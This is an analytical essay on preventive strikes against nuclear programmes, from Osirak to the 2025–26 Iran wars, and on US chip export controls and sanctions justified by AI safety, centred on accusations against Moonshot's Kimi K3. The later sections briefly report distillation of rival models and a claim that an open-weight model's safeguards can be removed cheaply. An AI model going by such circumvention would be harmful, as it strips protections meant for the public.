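Iraq bought the Osirak reactor from France in 1976. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 7 June 1981, before it started up, killing ten Iraqis and a French technician. Israel called the raid self-defence. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* recounts that Israel also argued it could not wait, because bombing a working reactor might have caused a meltdown.

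Israel's suspicions had some basis. Iraq had plenty of oil, had insisted on weapons-grade uranium as fuel, and had bought Italian equipment that could help to separate plutonium. But the reactor was poorly suited to making bombs. Hot Air's *The Osirak attack backfired and so will an attack on Iran* (2012) summarises a 2005 study in which the political scientist Dan Reiter found that Iraq would have needed several years to make enough plutonium for one weapon. French technicians worked at the site and IAEA inspectors visited it, so somebody would probably have noticed the attempt, and France could then have stopped supplying fuel. Roger Richter, an American inspector who resigned from the IAEA after the raid, told the US Senate that the inspections could not catch a determined cheat. His warning became more credible in 1991, when the agency learned that it had missed a secret Iraqi programme.

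On 19 June, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack in Resolution 487. It noted the IAEA's testimony that safeguards in Iraq had worked satisfactorily and called the raid "a serious threat to the entire safeguards regime". It also asked Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to the IAEA, which Israel has not done. The Council imposed no sanctions.

Israel's stated reason for bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 does not look like a pretext. Israel bombed only the nuclear centre it had complained about and did not change its reason afterwards. The prime minister, Menachem Begin, faced an election three weeks later, but his government had been preparing the attack for months. Israel's evidence was weak, however. It acted on a guess about Iraq's intentions, at a site where inspectors had a fair chance of detecting a breach.

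Disapproval of Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's nuclear reactor faded. In 1991 Dick Cheney, then the US defence secretary, gave a satellite photograph of the ruins, with a note of thanks, to the Israeli general who had commanded the air force. Farley writes in *In 1981, Israel's Deadly Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's Only Nuclear* that the strike became "respectable", which probably made it easier for the United States and others to consider preventive attacks.

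### Al Kibar, a reactor nobody had declared

Syria secretly built a reactor at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates, and Israel bombed it on 6 September 2007 after first asking the United States to do so. American intelligence agencies were confident that the building was a reactor, but had low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they could not find a plant for separating plutonium. Vice President Cheney argued for an American strike. President George W. Bush refused, saying that he could not justify an attack unless the agencies called it a weapons programme, which was a stricter standard than he had applied to Iraq.

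Israel had strong evidence, including photographs from inside the building, but neither it nor the United States gave any to the IAEA before the raid. The American government briefed the agency only in April 2008. By then Syria had bulldozed the ruins and built over the site. Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found particles of processed uranium, which Syria blamed on Israeli munitions. In May 2011 the IAEA judged that the building had "very likely" been a reactor. The agency's Board of Governors, the 35 states that oversee it, then found Syria in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council, where Russia and China opposed any action.

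Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, complained that Israel had bombed first and left the questions for later. An inspection before the raid might have established in weeks whether the site was a reactor, a question that instead took almost four years to settle. It would also have warned Syria, which could have refused entry while it loaded the fuel. The bombing deprived inspectors of evidence but prevented Syria from finishing the reactor. Israel said nothing publicly about the raid until 2018, so it had no public pretext to defend, and Syria could leave the attack unanswered without embarrassment.

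### Stuxnet and the cameras at Karaj

Security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm, in 2010. It looked for the Siemens controllers that ran the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. The worm sped the centrifuge motors up from their normal 1,064 hertz to 1,410, later slowed them to 2, then returned them to normal, and hid the changes from the operators. Journalists have traced it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has admitted responsibility.

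IAEA inspectors saw Iran disconnect about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the start of 2010, though nobody outside Iran knows how many the Stuxnet worm had broken. Iran's total output of enriched uranium still rose that year. The worm killed nobody, and inspections went on as before, so it harmed the IAEA's work less than any of the other attacks did.

When the Stuxnet worm struck, Iran was in breach of a 2006 Security Council order to stop enriching uranium, but the Council had authorised sanctions, not sabotage. A government that hides its part in an attack cannot tell the victim how to avoid the next one, so Stuxnet could slow Iran down but could not pressure it into complying.

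A later act of sabotage did damage the inspections. On 23 June 2021 an attack on a workshop at Karaj where Iran made centrifuge parts damaged IAEA monitoring equipment, and Iran then removed the agency's four cameras, according to the US Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026). The agency installed replacements in December, but in June 2022, after its Board passed a resolution criticising Iran, it had to remove all the equipment it had put in under Iran's 2015 nuclear deal. It has since lost track of how many centrifuges Iran has made, and says it cannot recover that knowledge.

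### What inspectors knew about Iran in June 2025

The case against Iran was much stronger than Israel's 1981 case against Iraq. An exile group revealed secret Iranian nuclear sites in 2002, and the IAEA later verified some of the group's claims. The IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in 2005. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran's military had worked on nuclear weapons until 2003 and then stopped.

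On 31 May 2025 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, reported that three undeclared sites in Iran had been part of a secret, structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s. Inspectors had found uranium particles at the sites. Iran had cleaned up the sites and given no credible explanation for the particles. In 2023 it had suggested that saboteurs might have planted the uranium. Sabotage was a real danger in Iran, but Iran offered no evidence that saboteurs had done this.

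Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* stresses that Grossi also found "no credible indications" of a current undeclared programme of that kind. American intelligence agencies had stated that year that "Iran is not building a nuclear weapon", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). But Iran was the only state without nuclear weapons that was making highly enriched uranium. It had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, which takes little further work to raise to the 90 per cent that weapons designers prefer. Grossi later said this could be enough for up to ten bombs.

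On 12 June the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against. The resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), lists Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019. The Board added that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons, but it did not find that Iran had diverted any. It put off reporting Iran to the Security Council and supported the talks then under way between Iran and the United States.

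Iran responded the same day by saying it would open a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and told the IAEA that inspectors could examine the design there. They planned to visit on 13 June but cancelled after Israel attacked that morning.

### The twelve-day war

Israel bombed Iran from 13 to 24 June 2025, hitting nuclear sites and killing senior commanders and nuclear scientists. The United States joined on 22 June with strikes on the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and on nuclear facilities at Isfahan. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran could produce a weapon in a very short time. By his own account, he had ordered preparations the previous November, so the Board's vote did not cause the attack, though it did make the attack easier to defend.

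Iran's highly enriched uranium, enough for several bombs, was a more serious danger than an unfinished reactor. But the strikes were still preventive, since neither the IAEA nor American intelligence agencies thought that Iran had decided to build a weapon. Trump dismissed the American assessment, saying that his director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, was wrong. The IAEA (2025) notes that its General Conference, in which all member states vote, has resolved that any armed attack on nuclear facilities "devoted to peaceful purposes" violates the UN Charter. An attacker can answer that the facilities were not peaceful, and the IAEA had just said that it could not be sure Iran's were.

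The attackers disagreed about what they had achieved. Trump insisted that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's programme, and Israel's atomic energy commission claimed a delay of "many years". The Pentagon estimated one to two years, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*, and unnamed officials told CNN that the centrifuges were largely intact. Satellite images later confirmed severe damage to the enrichment plants but could not show where the highly enriched uranium was.

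The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. Grossi replied that a national law could not change Iran's duties under its safeguards agreement. On 9 September he and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, including at the bombed sites.

### How snapback brought the sanctions back

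While that agreement was taking shape, European governments were restoring UN sanctions on Iran. The sanctions had ended under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran's 2015 deal with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States. In return, Iran had accepted tight limits, including a ban on enriching uranium above 3.67 per cent.

The negotiators expected Russia or China to veto new sanctions if Iran cheated, so they agreed on a procedure, known as "snapback", that a veto could not block. Any party to the deal could notify the Security Council of what it believed to be a significant breach. The Council then had thirty days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. Any permanent member, including the accuser, could veto that resolution, and if it failed, the old sanctions returned automatically.

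The Iran nuclear deal's snapback rule meant that an ally's veto could not protect Iran from renewed UN sanctions if it cheated, but it also let any one government in the deal bring the sanctions back by accusing Iran of a serious breach. The deal's joint commission did not rule on whether Iran was complying, so each government decided for itself.

In August 2020 the United States tried to exploit the Iran nuclear deal's snapback procedure to restore UN sanctions. Trump had left the deal in May 2018, while Iran was still keeping to it, and Iran began to exceed the limits in July 2019. Iran was therefore in breach when the US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, announced snapback. But the Security Council's president and most of its members replied that a state which had abandoned the deal could not use its procedures, and the UN did not restore the sanctions.

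Britain, France and Germany never left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. On 28 August 2025, seven weeks before their power to do so expired, they triggered snapback, the procedure for restoring UN sanctions. Iran had been enriching uranium to 60 per cent for years by then, so it was clearly in breach. The three countries offered to extend the deadline if Iran let inspectors back, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Those demands closely matched the breach, which counts against the charge that it was a pretext.

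China, Iran and Russia argued that the European states had stopped keeping their own promises and had skipped the deal's process for settling disputes. This objection had some merit, because the deal let Iran treat new American sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its commitments, as the US government has acknowledged. The three European states rejected that reading. On 19 September only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. A Chinese and Russian proposal for a delay failed a week later, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

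The Board passed another resolution on 20 November, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day, blaming snapback. The pressure was a legitimate response to a real breach, but because of it inspectors lost the arrangement that might have let them measure that breach.

### The war that began in February 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, during negotiations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Are Iran's Nuclear and Missile Capabilities*. They killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Trump said the goal was to "eliminate imminent threats". The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Conflict with Iran* reports that American officials wanted to destroy Iran's missiles and navy as well as keep it from getting a nuclear weapon, and that Trump suggested the attack might help topple the regime.

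The nuclear charge explains this war much less well than the strikes of 2025. Trump had insisted for months that he had obliterated the programme. In March Gabbard testified that Iran had not resumed enriching uranium, although US intelligence agencies believed that it intended to recover from the damage. Grossi said that month that he had no evidence of a structured effort to build weapons. Concern about the missing uranium could justify demanding access to it, or perhaps raiding the place where it was held, but it does not explain sinking Iran's navy.

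The attackers also did little damage to the nuclear programme they cited. US intelligence agencies concluded that the war had caused only "minimal damage" to it and that Iran still needed about a year to build a bomb, according to Middle East Eye's *US intel says war on Iran has not set back Iran's nuclear*. Defenders can reply that destroying missiles served the same end, because missiles protect a nuclear programme and would one day carry its warheads. But that argument would justify attacking almost any part of Iran's armed forces. The conduct of the war suggests that the attackers had several aims and that the nuclear charge was the most acceptable public reason for the war.

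In June Iran and the United States signed a memorandum that would have required Iran, at a minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium. In return the United States would have waived sanctions, according to the Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). The two countries missed the memorandum's 60-day deadline for a full settlement, and the arrangement broke down. On 5 December Araghchi said Iran would return to talks if Washington met seven demands, according to Geo News' *Tehran lays down conditions for US diplomacy* (2026).

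### Inspectors as suspected spies

Iran has long accused the IAEA of helping its enemies. After the sabotage at Karaj, Iranian officials suggested that the attackers might have exploited the agency's cameras, which Grossi called absurd. In 2025 they accused the agency of passing confidential information to Israel. No public evidence shows that it did, and the sites at Natanz and Fordow had been publicly known for years. The agency also could not have guided anyone to the new plant at Isfahan, since in November 2026 it still did not know exactly where the plant was.

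Suspicion of inspectors is understandable, since American agencies used weapons inspectors to spy on Iraq in the 1990s. In autumn 2026 the United States offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), Iran wrote to the IAEA that nobody must disclose, misuse or exploit what the agency's inspectors learned.

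Even if the inspectors were honest, Iran would have to reveal where its uranium is to account for it, and its enemies could then bomb the site. An innocent government would fear this nearly as much as one hiding a weapons programme, so Iran's refusal is weaker evidence of guilt than it would have been before the strikes.

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in twenty years. The Associated Press' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026) quotes Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, as saying that the attackers had disrupted inspections and then used the disruption "as a pretext".

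Gharibabadi had a point about the United States, which had bombed the sites that inspectors could not enter and then co-sponsored the resolution. But the other three sponsors, Britain, France and Germany, had not taken part in the strikes. The Board's main complaint, about uranium traces that Iran had failed to explain since 2019, also predated the strikes.

*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that by November, the only site inspectors had visited in the previous quarter was the undamaged power station at Bushehr. The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks on highly enriched uranium, but nobody had checked Iran's for seventeen months. Four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle remained. Iran answered that it could not discuss monitoring while Trump was threatening its nuclear sites.

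### Do attacks delay a bomb or hasten it?

Defenders of force can point to real results. Amos Yadlin, who flew in the Osirak raid and headed Israel's military intelligence during the attack on Al Kibar, has argued that neither Iraq nor Syria ever fully resumed its programme. He is right about Syria, and the Islamic State later captured the area around Al Kibar, where a finished reactor would have been dangerous in its hands. In Iran, the 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three known working enrichment plants. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig argues that bombing also deters other governments, which must now expect "a devastating confrontation with the Pentagon" (quoted in The Hill's *Trump's bombs won't solve the nuclear proliferation problem*).

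Iraq is a much worse example for the defenders. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources and found that the raid led Iraq to start a covert weapons programme. The raid also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The new programme was grossly inefficient, yet within a decade Iraq was on the threshold of a weapon. The 1991 war and the inspections that followed ended the programme. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* uses her findings to argue against bombing Iran.

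A simple model shows how an attack can both delay a bomb and make one more likely. Suppose that a state has a constant yearly rate h of deciding to build a bomb, and then needs b years to finish it. The probability that it has a bomb after T years, if T is longer than b, is:

P = 1 − e^(−h(T − b))

In an invented example, a government's hazard rate for deciding to build a bomb is 3 per cent a year, and building one takes a year. An attack destroys equipment, which raises the building time to four years, but it also convinces the leadership that it needs a deterrent, which raises the hazard rate to 10 per cent. After four years the probability of a bomb is 9 per cent without the attack and zero with it. After ten years it is 24 per cent without the attack and 45 per cent with it. The attack makes a bomb less likely for a little over five years and more likely after that.

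A government can avoid this result by striking again whenever the programme recovers, as the United States and Israel did eight months after the first attack on Iran. But it must then detect the recovery, which is harder once inspectors have left. Delay can also be useful if a friendlier government takes power in the meantime.

Nuclear sites have been attacked too rarely to show statistically whether attacks work. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941. Many took place during wars already under way, and attackers choose targets they expect to destroy. Nobody can observe what Iraq would have done with an intact reactor. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* concludes that strikes may halt a programme temporarily but can drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security, and that this danger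 is greatest where the target already has advanced nuclear skills, as Iran does.

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps collected every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They found that governments were more likely to attack when they believed the other state might use nuclear weapons or otherwise behave aggressively. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them. In the published version (2010), Fuhrmann and Kreps argue that past violent conflict between the two states also makes an attack more likely.

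On this evidence, governments attack their enemies' nuclear programmes whether or not inspectors have found a breach. This does not make the attacks pretexts, because a bomb is more dangerous in an enemy's hands, but an attacker who claims to be enforcing a rule is usually giving only part of the reason.

### Israel, India and North Korea

Israel, which has unacknowledged nuclear weapons and has never joined the NPT, has bombed reactors and enrichment plants in three countries that did join. *Israel's preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear* (Chellaney, 2025) describes this as an attempt to preserve a nuclear monopoly by force. The United States accuses Iran of endangering the treaty but does not press Israel to open its facilities to inspectors, although it voted for Resolution 487, which asked Israel to do so.

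India also stayed outside the NPT. It tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and tested weapons in 1998. The United States imposed sanctions, then lifted them. In 2008 it persuaded the main nuclear exporters to exempt India from their ban on nuclear trade with states that refuse full inspections.

The legal answer to the charge of double standards is that Israel and India never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they did not break it by building nuclear weapons. Iran signed it and then hid nuclear work from inspectors. This argument is sound as far as it goes, but it implies that signing exposes a state to accusation. It also cannot justify Israel's role, since a state outside the treaty has a weak claim to enforce it with bombs.

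North Korea does not fit the legal answer. It joined the NPT in 1985, and in 1993 it refused an IAEA demand to inspect two suspicious sites. The agency's Board reported it to the Security Council. The United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor in 1994 but negotiated instead. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Its breach was worse than anything inspectors have proved against Iran, yet nobody has attacked it. Fuhrmann and Kreps found no general evidence that fear of retaliation holds attackers back, but this case is hard to explain without North Korea's artillery within range of Seoul and, later, its bomb.

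Iranian leaders can see that North Korea built a bomb and was not attacked, while Iran was bombed without having built one. After the 2026 strikes they threatened to leave the NPT, according to the Arms Control Association's *Country Resources*. The treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Iran could cite two rounds of bombing, but its accusers would take the notice as proof that they had been right.

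## Sanctions and export controls defended in the name of AI safety

Governments already punish alleged AI misconduct, mainly by withholding chips and blacklisting companies. The United States does this most, because American firms design the best AI chips and American rules also cover many chips made abroad with US technology. China has begun to retaliate with similar measures. No international inspection body examines the accusations behind these measures.

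### Who decides, and on what evidence

| American measure | Who decides | Evidence needed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Commerce Department, sometimes on White House orders | None about a particular buyer | The exporter can appeal a refused licence within the department |
| Entity List | A committee of several departments | Specific facts suggesting a significant risk | The firm can ask the same committee to remove it |
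| Asset sanctions | Treasury, under powers the president invokes | Reason to believe the charge, which may rest on secret files | The target can petition Treasury and sue |
| Bans on models or firms | Congress, or a department acting under a statute | Whatever persuades lawmakers or officials | The target can sue |

Chip export controls apply to a whole class of goods, so the government can impose them without accusing any buyer. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends the controls to chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre selling "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in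 China.

The rule's threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800 (989 × 16), so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. The rule is already in force, though the Commerce Department is taking public comments until January. The department's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. A 2018 law exempts export controls from most of the court review that other federal rules face.

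The Entity List names particular firms. Sending a listed firm American goods or technology requires a licence, which the Commerce Department usually refuses. A majority of the committee that maintains the list can add a firm, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. In November 2026 the committee listed the Singapore company Megaspeed and six other firms in Southeast Asia. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the stated ground, a "significant risk" of the firms "being or becoming involved" in diverting advanced chips. The department did not allege in the listing that any diversion had taken place, which shows that a listing can punish a firm for what it might do later.

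Asset sanctions are harsher, because they freeze a target's property in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with the target. Foreign banks often cut the target off too, for fear of losing access to dollars. A law passed in 2023 directs the president to sanction foreigners responsible for significant theft of American trade secrets. Judges can review such sanctions, though they defer to the government on security and may read classified evidence that the target never sees.

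Congress can also ban products by name. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a Senate defence bill that would stop the Pentagon from using models made by ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, or models substantially derived from theirs. Another bill would cover the whole federal government. Neither had become law by mid-October. A judge rejected Huawei's challenge to a procurement ban in 2020, but in 2021 another judge blocked the Defense Department from barring American investment in the phone maker Xiaomi. The department's evidence of military ties included a state award to Xiaomi's founder and the company's investments in 5G and AI.

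### The accusation against Moonshot

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released its Kimi K3 model on 15 July 2026. K3 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run it using its 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. It did well at coding and reasoning, and within a week American officials were accusing Moonshot of building it improperly.

One charge was distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. AI companies commonly do this with their own models. Doing it with a rival's model usually breaks the rival's terms of service, but Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that it is not illegal.

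On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale and had obtained restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Moonshot's K3 incorporated Fable 5's outputs. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the alleged copying a "heist".

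Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese AI model makers. Reuters' *As AI grows more powerful, a U.S.-China feud threatens safety efforts* (2026) describes his warning as a response to Kratsios's accusation, but the trade site SiliconANGLE published *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) on 21 July, the evening before Kratsios made it. The public therefore heard about the threatened sanctions before the detailed allegation, though officials may simply have coordinated badly.

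*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several AI researchers called the claims "political" and "reckless" and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked that his company must have trained a frontier model in fifteen days, since Fable 5 went public on 1 July.

Xian's joke is a good answer to the claim that K3 is a copy of Fable 5, but it does not rule out some distillation. Fable 5 was also briefly available before 12 June, when a US government directive led Anthropic to switch it off, and a laboratory can do most of its training first and add a rival's outputs near the end. Anthropic's records of who sent which questions and Moonshot's training data could help settle the matter, but neither company has let a neutral examiner see them.

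The charge about chips was no easier to judge. Stan (2026), in *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with it, though he had an obvious interest in disagreeing. Commerce opened an investigation. Smuggling chips into China would have been a clear breach, but the law on renting them in another country was doubtful. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman who wanted stricter rules, had told colleagues that the controls on physical exports did not apply to remote access. The November rule closed that gap. Morrison Foerster calls the government's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable".

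### China's reply and what happened next

China's commerce ministry answered on 27 July. According to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026), the ministry called the accusations unfounded and the American approach "AI hegemony", and it threatened to take "all necessary measures". It also said that many American companies distil Chinese models, and that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese models. Reuters had earlier reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreigners' use of Chinese models.

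Analysts feared that the quarrel would wreck the planned US-China dialogue on AI, but the two governments held it in September. Zhou found that by 15 October the United States had not added any Chinese laboratory to the Entity List over distillation. By early December, no sanctions on Moonshot over K3 had become public.

In November, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents, and found that Chinese organisations were using the output of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways. This finding makes the charge against Moonshot more believable, but it does not show what K3 was trained on.

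The companies' own defences may have done more than the threat of sanctions. According to Zhou, Anthropic said it had banned tens of thousands of accounts and cut the volume of reasoning outsiders could extract by 90 to 99 per cent. The company put its detector's false alarm rate below 0.1 per cent, but acknowledged that its measures could disrupt legitimate customers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report, cites unnamed sources who said such safeguards had helped to delay the next flagship model from Z.AI, also known as Zhipu. According to the same report, Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses foreign computing power entirely.

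### Why supporters call the controls a safety measure

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a copy may lack that training. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* warned that illicitly distilled models were unlikely to keep such safeguards, and that foreign laboratories could pass the unprotected capabilities to armies, intelligence services and surveillance agencies. If a copy's weights are published, nobody can recall them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it loses business to cheap copies, but its technical point is sound.

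The evidence about hacking is stronger than the evidence about Moonshot. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites an American laboratory's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's American developer had thought it too dangerous for general release. Government testers called the Zhipu model the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet. The committees added that a user could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing.

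The committees also point to South Korea, where an attacker broke into several large banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. Public reports said the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. This is good evidence that open-weight models can do harm, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek or Beijing intended the attack, since a criminal could run the same kind of tool on an American open-weight model.

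Claims of military use are harder for outsiders to check. In 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations, and that its name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the armed forces and related bodies. Reuters could not independently verify this. The House report has one annex on Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force, and another that is classified. But an army can buy a widely available model without becoming its developer's partner. Researchers linked to the Chinese military have also adapted Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta.

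Chip controls have an advantage over sanctions on a model's developer because a shortage of chips delays the model itself. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, stresses that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so restrictions have to work before then. If the next Chinese model would be better at hacking, a six-month delay would give banks and hospitals time to repair their software. This is the best safety argument for the controls, and it holds even if Moonshot never copied anything.

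### Containment, and chips for a share of the revenue

Chinese officials say that security is a pretext for holding China back, and American politicians have made many statements they can cite as evidence. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), its chairman, John Moolenaar, praised the November rule both for keeping chips out of "ill-intentioned hands" and for helping to protect "America's lead in the AI race". The House report that warns about hacking also says that American developers struggle to match Chinese prices, and its first set of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". Anthropic has also said it supports export controls to help maintain the American lead.

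These statements do not prove that the safety argument is a pretext, because the people who made them think the lead is a form of security. But on that view, a Chinese laboratory with perfect safeguards would still be a threat, so the complaint is about who owns the model.

Washington's decisions on chip sales to China fit the security case badly. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with earlier controls. It reversed the decision in July, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales to China. In December President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the faster H200, which has the same rated speed as the H100, in return for a 25 per cent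 share.

A payment to the US Treasury does nothing to make a chip safer in Chinese hands. Defenders can reasonably argue for the sales themselves, since both chips were older than Nvidia's best and Chinese firms dependent on Nvidia would buy less from Huawei. But if the sales were safe, the earlier ban was hard to justify on security grounds, and if they were dangerous, the government accepted money to allow them. The 2018 export control law also forbids officials to charge for considering a licence application.

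Diplomacy has affected the controls as much as money has. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the interagency panel approved more than 100 listings in 2025, including DeepSeek's, but the administration held them back to avoid friction with Beijing. Commerce had also been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Trump suggesting that Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a "blow up" with China. A government may sensibly put peace ahead of one blacklisting, but it is then treating the alleged danger as something it can bargain over.

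China also mixes its reasons for export controls. In June 2026 it barred exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to ten American firms. Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson who acknowledged that the move was a response to an American blacklist, but said it also honoured China's "non-proliferation commitments". Two of the ten firms, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, belong to the rare-earth industry, which Washington is building up to reduce its dependence on China.

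### What trade law lets a panel ask

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, generally forbids World Trade Organization (WTO) members to ban or limit exports. Article XXI makes an exception for action that a member "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must also relate to nuclear materials, relate to trade in arms or other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military, or be taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

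For decades it was unclear whether the words "considers necessary" left the judgment entirely to the state that invoked them. A WTO panel first decided the question in 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods from crossing Russian territory to Central Asia. Russia replied that no panel could review a security measure, and the United States supported that view.

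The panel held that judges, not the government claiming one, must decide whether an emergency exists. It defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability around a state. A government may largely define its own security interests, but it must do so in good faith, and its measures must be at least plausible as a way to protect them. Russia still won, because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 plainly amounted to an emergency and its limits on transit were not implausible.

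Later panels used the same approach to rule against governments:

- In 2020 a panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency. It let Saudi Arabia deny a Qatari broadcaster access to Saudi lawyers, but found no plausible security reason for refusing to prosecute a pirate channel that was stealing the broadcaster's programmes.
- In December 2022 panels held that a global glut of steel and aluminium was not an emergency that could justify American tariffs.
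- Later that month another panel rejected an American rule that goods from Hong Kong must carry a "China" label. Tension over Hong Kong was real, the panel found, but not grave enough.

The United States appealed the 2022 rulings to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had no judges since 2020 because the United States blocked new appointments. The rulings are therefore not binding. China filed a WTO complaint about the chip controls in December 2022, and the United States answered that the WTO could not review matters of national security. No panel has ruled on the controls.

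If a panel did review the controls, the United States would struggle to call its relations with China an emergency in the autumn when the two presidents exchanged visits and opened an AI dialogue. The clause on supplying a military fits better, since armies do use these chips, but it is harder to apply to a civilian laboratory renting them in Malaysia. The panel could also ask how a 25 per cent payment protects security. Even a ruling in Washington's favour would not prove that the United States was sincere, since the controls would need only to be plausible as a security measure.

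### How the accusers have behaved

The two governments' conduct looks mixed when tested for shifting reasons. American officials cited nuclear weapons, military modernisation and human rights abuses when they introduced the chip controls in 2022, and have since added cheating, cyberattacks and the race for AI. Part of that change has an innocent explanation, because models have become much better at hacking since then. The policy's swings between bans and sales are more telling. Officials kept describing the danger in similar terms throughout, so something other than the danger was deciding the policy.

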